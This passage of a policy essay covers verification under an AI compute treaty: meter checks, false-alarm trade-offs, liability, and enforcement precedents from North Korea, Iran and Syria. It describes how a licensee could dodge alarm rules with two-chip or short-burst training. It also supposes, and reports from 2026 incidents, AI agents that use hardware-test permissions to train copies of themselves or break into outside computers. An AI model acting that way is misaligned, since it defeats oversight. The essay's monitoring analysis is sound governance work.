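| Suspend or revoke the licence | Head of the inspectorate for a temporary stop; member states for anything longer | Temporary stop at any time; vote within 21 days | |

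These deadlines are short by treaty standards. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets no deadline and leaves the states to consult and negotiate. A laboratory with inspectors in the building should answer faster than a government, because in five days the example facility could do 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half of R-1.

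The inspector cannot measure Saturday's computing again, but can compare the backup meter's readings with the main meter's, check the clocks, and run a known job on one server to test whether the meters measure it correctly. If the backup meter recorded low, steady power all day, the main meter is probably faulty. The inspector then closes the case but keeps a record, because failures that recurred every other weekend would need a different explanation.

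If both meters agree, the head of the resident team asks the licensee for an explanation and orders it to preserve every file and log from the 50 servers. Suppose the licensee replies that technicians were testing the cooling system under full load and forgot to log the test. Inspectors can ask the technicians to repeat the test on one server. If the new power reading resembles Saturday's, the only fault is a missing log entry.

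If it looks quite different, inspectors need to know whether Saturday was an exception, so they compare the meter readings with the log for every night and weekend in the past three months. They also repeat some of the small runs the licensee did log. If one entry in 20 were false, repeating 45 runs would give a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry.

A special inspection brings in people from headquarters who have not worked with the resident team. They copy the storage, search staff messages and interview everyone who had access to the servers that Saturday. The 50 servers stay switched off in the meantime, so the licensee gains nothing by delaying.

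Inspectors should report what they observed, what the licensee answered, and which points remain open. A case that nobody can resolve should have consequences of its own, because otherwise a licensee that had broken the rules would do best to destroy the evidence.

The evidence needed should depend on the penalty. Inspectors' inability to confirm what the chips did should be enough to stop the chips for a few days, but revoking the licence should require them to show a breach. The MIRI draft makes a similar distinction. Operators must switch off their hardware whenever the technical body judges that it cannot verify how the hardware is being used, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Harsher measures, such as sanctions or the surrender of chips, require a finding by the Executive Council. The Council's consensus rule would protect the United States and China here too, so a majority vote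 that excludes the host state would be better for licensed facilities.

### The burden of false alarms

Saturday's mismatch is fairly easy to take seriously because it involved 50 servers for most of a day. A single chip that behaves oddly for ten seconds is a much harder case, and there would be many such cases.

Kimpson's test had one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours. At that rate, inspectors who monitored all 1,000 chips separately would get about 2,700 false alarms a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 450 hours of work a day, and the example team has only ten people.

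That rate rests on a single alarm, which went off on an idle chip, so the true rate could be very different. Kimpson's 95% upper limit for idle chips is 0.6 alarms an hour, or about 14,000 a day for the facility. A similar calculation for the lower limit gives about 150 a day. False alarms may also come in clusters. If a software update changed how every chip used power, all 1,000 monitors might go off together, and inspectors would have one problem to solve instead of 1,000. Inspectors would need several weeks of readings from many chips to know how many staff to hire.

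Combining signals would reduce the load. Inspectors could wait until several of a server's eight chips raised an alarm within the same minute. The figures below assume Kimpson's rate and independent false alarms.

| Inspectors respond when an alarm comes from | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|
| Any one chip | 2,700 a day |
| Two chips in one server within a minute | 18 a day |
| Three chips in one server within a minute | One every two weeks |

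With one false alarm every two weeks, inspectors could investigate each one properly. If the licensee committed one real violation a year, about one alarm in 26 would be genuine. With 18 false alarms a day, about one alarm in 6,600 would be genuine, and inspectors would soon expect every alarm to be false.

However, the stricter rule misses more violations. A licensee that knew about the three-chip rule could use two chips in every server. Those 250 chips could do 10^22 FLOP in about 28 hours if the network between the servers were fast enough. If inspectors added a rule for alarms that last more than a minute, the licensee could work in shorter bursts. Keeping the exact rules secret from the licensee would therefore help, though the treaty's members would have to approve them.

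Inspectors can also adjust how unusual a reading has to be before it counts. At every threshold Kimpson tried, the monitor caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, with no more than four false alarms on the idle chip. But the monitor scored each five-second reading by how much it differed from permitted work, and the scores for permitted and undeclared work overlapped. Permitted work scored as high as 0.68, while the training and other undeclared work in the comparison scored between 0.66 and 0.71. A threshold high enough to clear all the permitted work would have missed some of the training.

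Kimpson's monitor also cannot distinguish training from other undeclared work, such as a scientific calculation. Kimpson compares the monitor's alarms to anomalies in nuclear safeguards, which prompt an investigation but do not establish a violation.

### Who or what started the job

If the special inspection finds that the Saturday job did train a model, there are still three possible causes. A fault in the scheduling software may have put a permitted job on the wrong servers and left it out of the log. A manager may have ordered a forbidden run. Or an AI agent that the laboratory uses for research may have started the run without being told to.

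If a software fault caused the discrepancy, the fault should recur when inspectors recreate the conditions, and the job should match one in the approved plans. If a manager ordered the run, inspectors may find messages, a false log entry, or a researcher waiting for the results. If an agent started it, a complete record of the agent's instructions and actions should show where it departed from what people had asked it to do. For example, the agent might have had permission to run hardware tests and used it to train a copy of itself.

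Nuclear inspectors have no real equivalent of this third cause, because centrifuges do not act on their own. The closest is an employee who disobeys orders, but inspectors can interview an employee, and a court can punish one. In several incidents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents broke into outside computers during tests without instructions to do so.

A dishonest licensee could use "the AI did it" as an excuse. A manager could give an agent a goal that it could reach only by breaking the rules, then deny ordering the breach. The agent's own account might also be false. The licensee should therefore have to prove that the agent acted alone, and the proof should come from records that neither the agent nor the managers could alter. If those records were missing, the inspectorate would treat the run as the licensee's decision. This would be hard on an honest licensee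 whose agent had deleted the records, but the licensee chose where to keep them.

The licensee should answer for a breach by an AI agent even when it can prove that nobody ordered the breach. The licensee gave the agent its permissions and can take them away, whereas a fine or the loss of a licence does not deter the agent. If another company supplied the agent, the licensee can claim damages from that company later. The government should answer to other states for ensuring that the licensee complies, and individual employees should answer for what they ordered or concealed.

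There is a good argument against a uniform penalty. The facility exists to study AI systems that may misbehave, so some breaches are likely even at a careful laboratory. As with unexpected results, punishing an honest report would give staff a reason to hide the next incident. Whatever the cause, the immediate response should be to stop the chips and lock away the weights. After that, a licensee that reported the agent promptly might only have to restrict what its agents can do, while one that hid the breach should face the penalty for a deliberate violation. A laboratory whose agents break the rules three times in a year should probably lose its licence even if it reported each breach, because it cannot control what it is studying.

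### North Korea, 1992–94

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples and dated them by measuring americium, which builds up in plutonium at a known rate after purification. The results showed that North Korea had separated plutonium in several operations over about three years. American satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste.

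North Korea refused to let inspectors examine the two sites, and on 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection. Its board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the nuclear treaty instead. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, which was faster than in any later case in this section.

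The Council asked North Korea in May to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, then in 1994 unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel that could have shown how much plutonium the country had made. In October the United States negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal put off the special inspection for years, and the inspection never took place.

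Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, so the crisis did limit North Korea's programme. But the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences of leaving did not stop the programme.

### Iran from 2005 to November 2026

The IAEA's board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, three years after an opposition group had revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz. It reported Iran to the Security Council the following February. The Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and, when Iran refused, imposed the first of several rounds of sanctions in December 2006. Wasil credits the sanctions with bringing about the negotiations that led to the 2015 deal. The deal came nine years after the first sanctions, and Iran went on enriching uranium in the meantime.

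The board made a second finding on 12 June 2025, because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but in November Iran declared that agreement over.

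The board had not yet reported its June finding to the Security Council. Doing so required another vote. Under the IAEA's statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance, but there is no deadline. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, counts three times that the board put off the decision. A new war began on 28 February 2026. The board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran, almost 15 months after the finding.

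The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Security Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto its decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador argued that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The country's president said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

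At a Security Council meeting in October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but, as of mid-November, no other site in recent months (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Grossi suggested that inspectors return gradually. Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

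Before the 2025 strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site but does not know how much survived in total. The agency says it cannot confirm that Iran has diverted none of its declared material, but this does not show that anyone has moved the uranium.

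### Syria loses its vote

The Syrian case shows that an inspectorate can identify violators without the Security Council. Until late 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia then vetoed its renewal, and in June 2018 the OPCW's members gave the task to the OPCW alone. In April 2020 the OPCW's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

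The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the facilities involved. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Wasil notes that Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

The vote was a public judgement that Russia could not veto, but Syria lost little that it needed. Its declaration was still incomplete when the Assad government fell.

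### Good evidence and weak penalties

| Case | Time to a finding | Time from finding to penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 10 months from the first inspections | No UN sanctions until after the 2006 test | An eight-year freeze, then a bomb |
| Iran, 2005 | 3 years from public exposure | 15 months to UN sanctions | Continued enrichment, then the 2015 deal |
| Iran, 2025 | About 6 years from the first failures the board cited | 15 months to a referral | No access to the bombed sites |
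| Syria | 3 years from the attack | 1 year to the loss of its vote | An incomplete declaration |

The inspectors were fairly good at detecting violations once they knew where to look, although outsiders had often told them where. In North Korea they exposed a false declaration with a few samples. In Syria they established who had carried out an attack in the middle of a war.

The enforcement record is much worse. None of the four findings led the government concerned to correct its behaviour promptly, and this was mostly the fault of the member states rather than the inspectors. Better sensors would not have changed Russia's vote on Syria, for example. A review that counted only what inspectors found would therefore make nuclear inspection look more effective than it was.

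These delays would be even more damaging with AI. In the 51 days between the request for a special inspection in North Korea and the board's finding, the example facility could do 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the compute of the largest run its licence allows. In the 15 months before the board reported Iran, the facility could do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Suspending the licence at once

A licensed laboratory needs permission to continue operating. The inspectorate therefore does not have to persuade the Security Council to impose a penalty if it can shut down the chips during a dispute.

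*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this with withholding tax from wages, which is easier than recovering unpaid tax later. One method it discusses is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid authorisation. The paper acknowledges that some of its hardware proposals are not ready. A single building could start with something simpler, such as a switch that cuts the power unless inspectors renew its authorisation every day.

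The 2015 Iran deal is a precedent for making the penalty automatic. Under the deal, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not keep the sanctions suspended on their own. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China could not prevent this, but they disputed that the sanctions were legally in force, and Iran did not reopen its sites.

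A mistaken stop would also do less harm than a mistaken sanction. R-1 saves a checkpoint every two minutes, so an abrupt stop would lose very little work. If inspectors stopped one server for a full day after each of 26 false alarms a year, the facility would lose about 5,000 chip-hours, or less than 0.1% of its annual capacity. Stopping all 1,000 chips for a week would lose 168,000 chip-hours, almost as many as R-1 uses, so the inspectorate should do that only when it cannot tell which servers are involved.

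The main danger is that someone will misuse the switch. Scher and colleagues suggest, as options, switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or hardware that needs approval from several countries to keep running. Either country, or a hacker, could then stop a rival's laboratory for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The inspectorate could require written reasons for every stop and have an independent panel end, within three days, any stop that lacked evidence. But a panel that restarted the chips too easily would bring back the delays that the switch was meant to avoid.

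Suspension would work best against a licensee that had deceived its own government, because the police would enforce the order and the laboratory would have no other source of electricity. A government that supported the violation could send engineers to bypass the switch within hours, but other countries would find out immediately and would know the bypass was deliberate without having to interpret a power reading. A regulator may also hesitate to use its authority, as the NRC did when it failed to close Davis-Besse in time. That is a reason to let the authorisation expire automatically when monitoring fails.

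Switching off the chips does not recover weights that someone has already copied or affect a hidden site. If a government kept the chips running, the case would still end up in the Security Council. Binding action there needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the United States or China, both permanent members, could block it.

The MIRI draft therefore lets countries act on their own. They would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the facility. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but 17 months later inspectors still could not say where all the uranium was. Inspectors might have the same difficulty finding every copy of the model after an attack on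 an AI laboratory.
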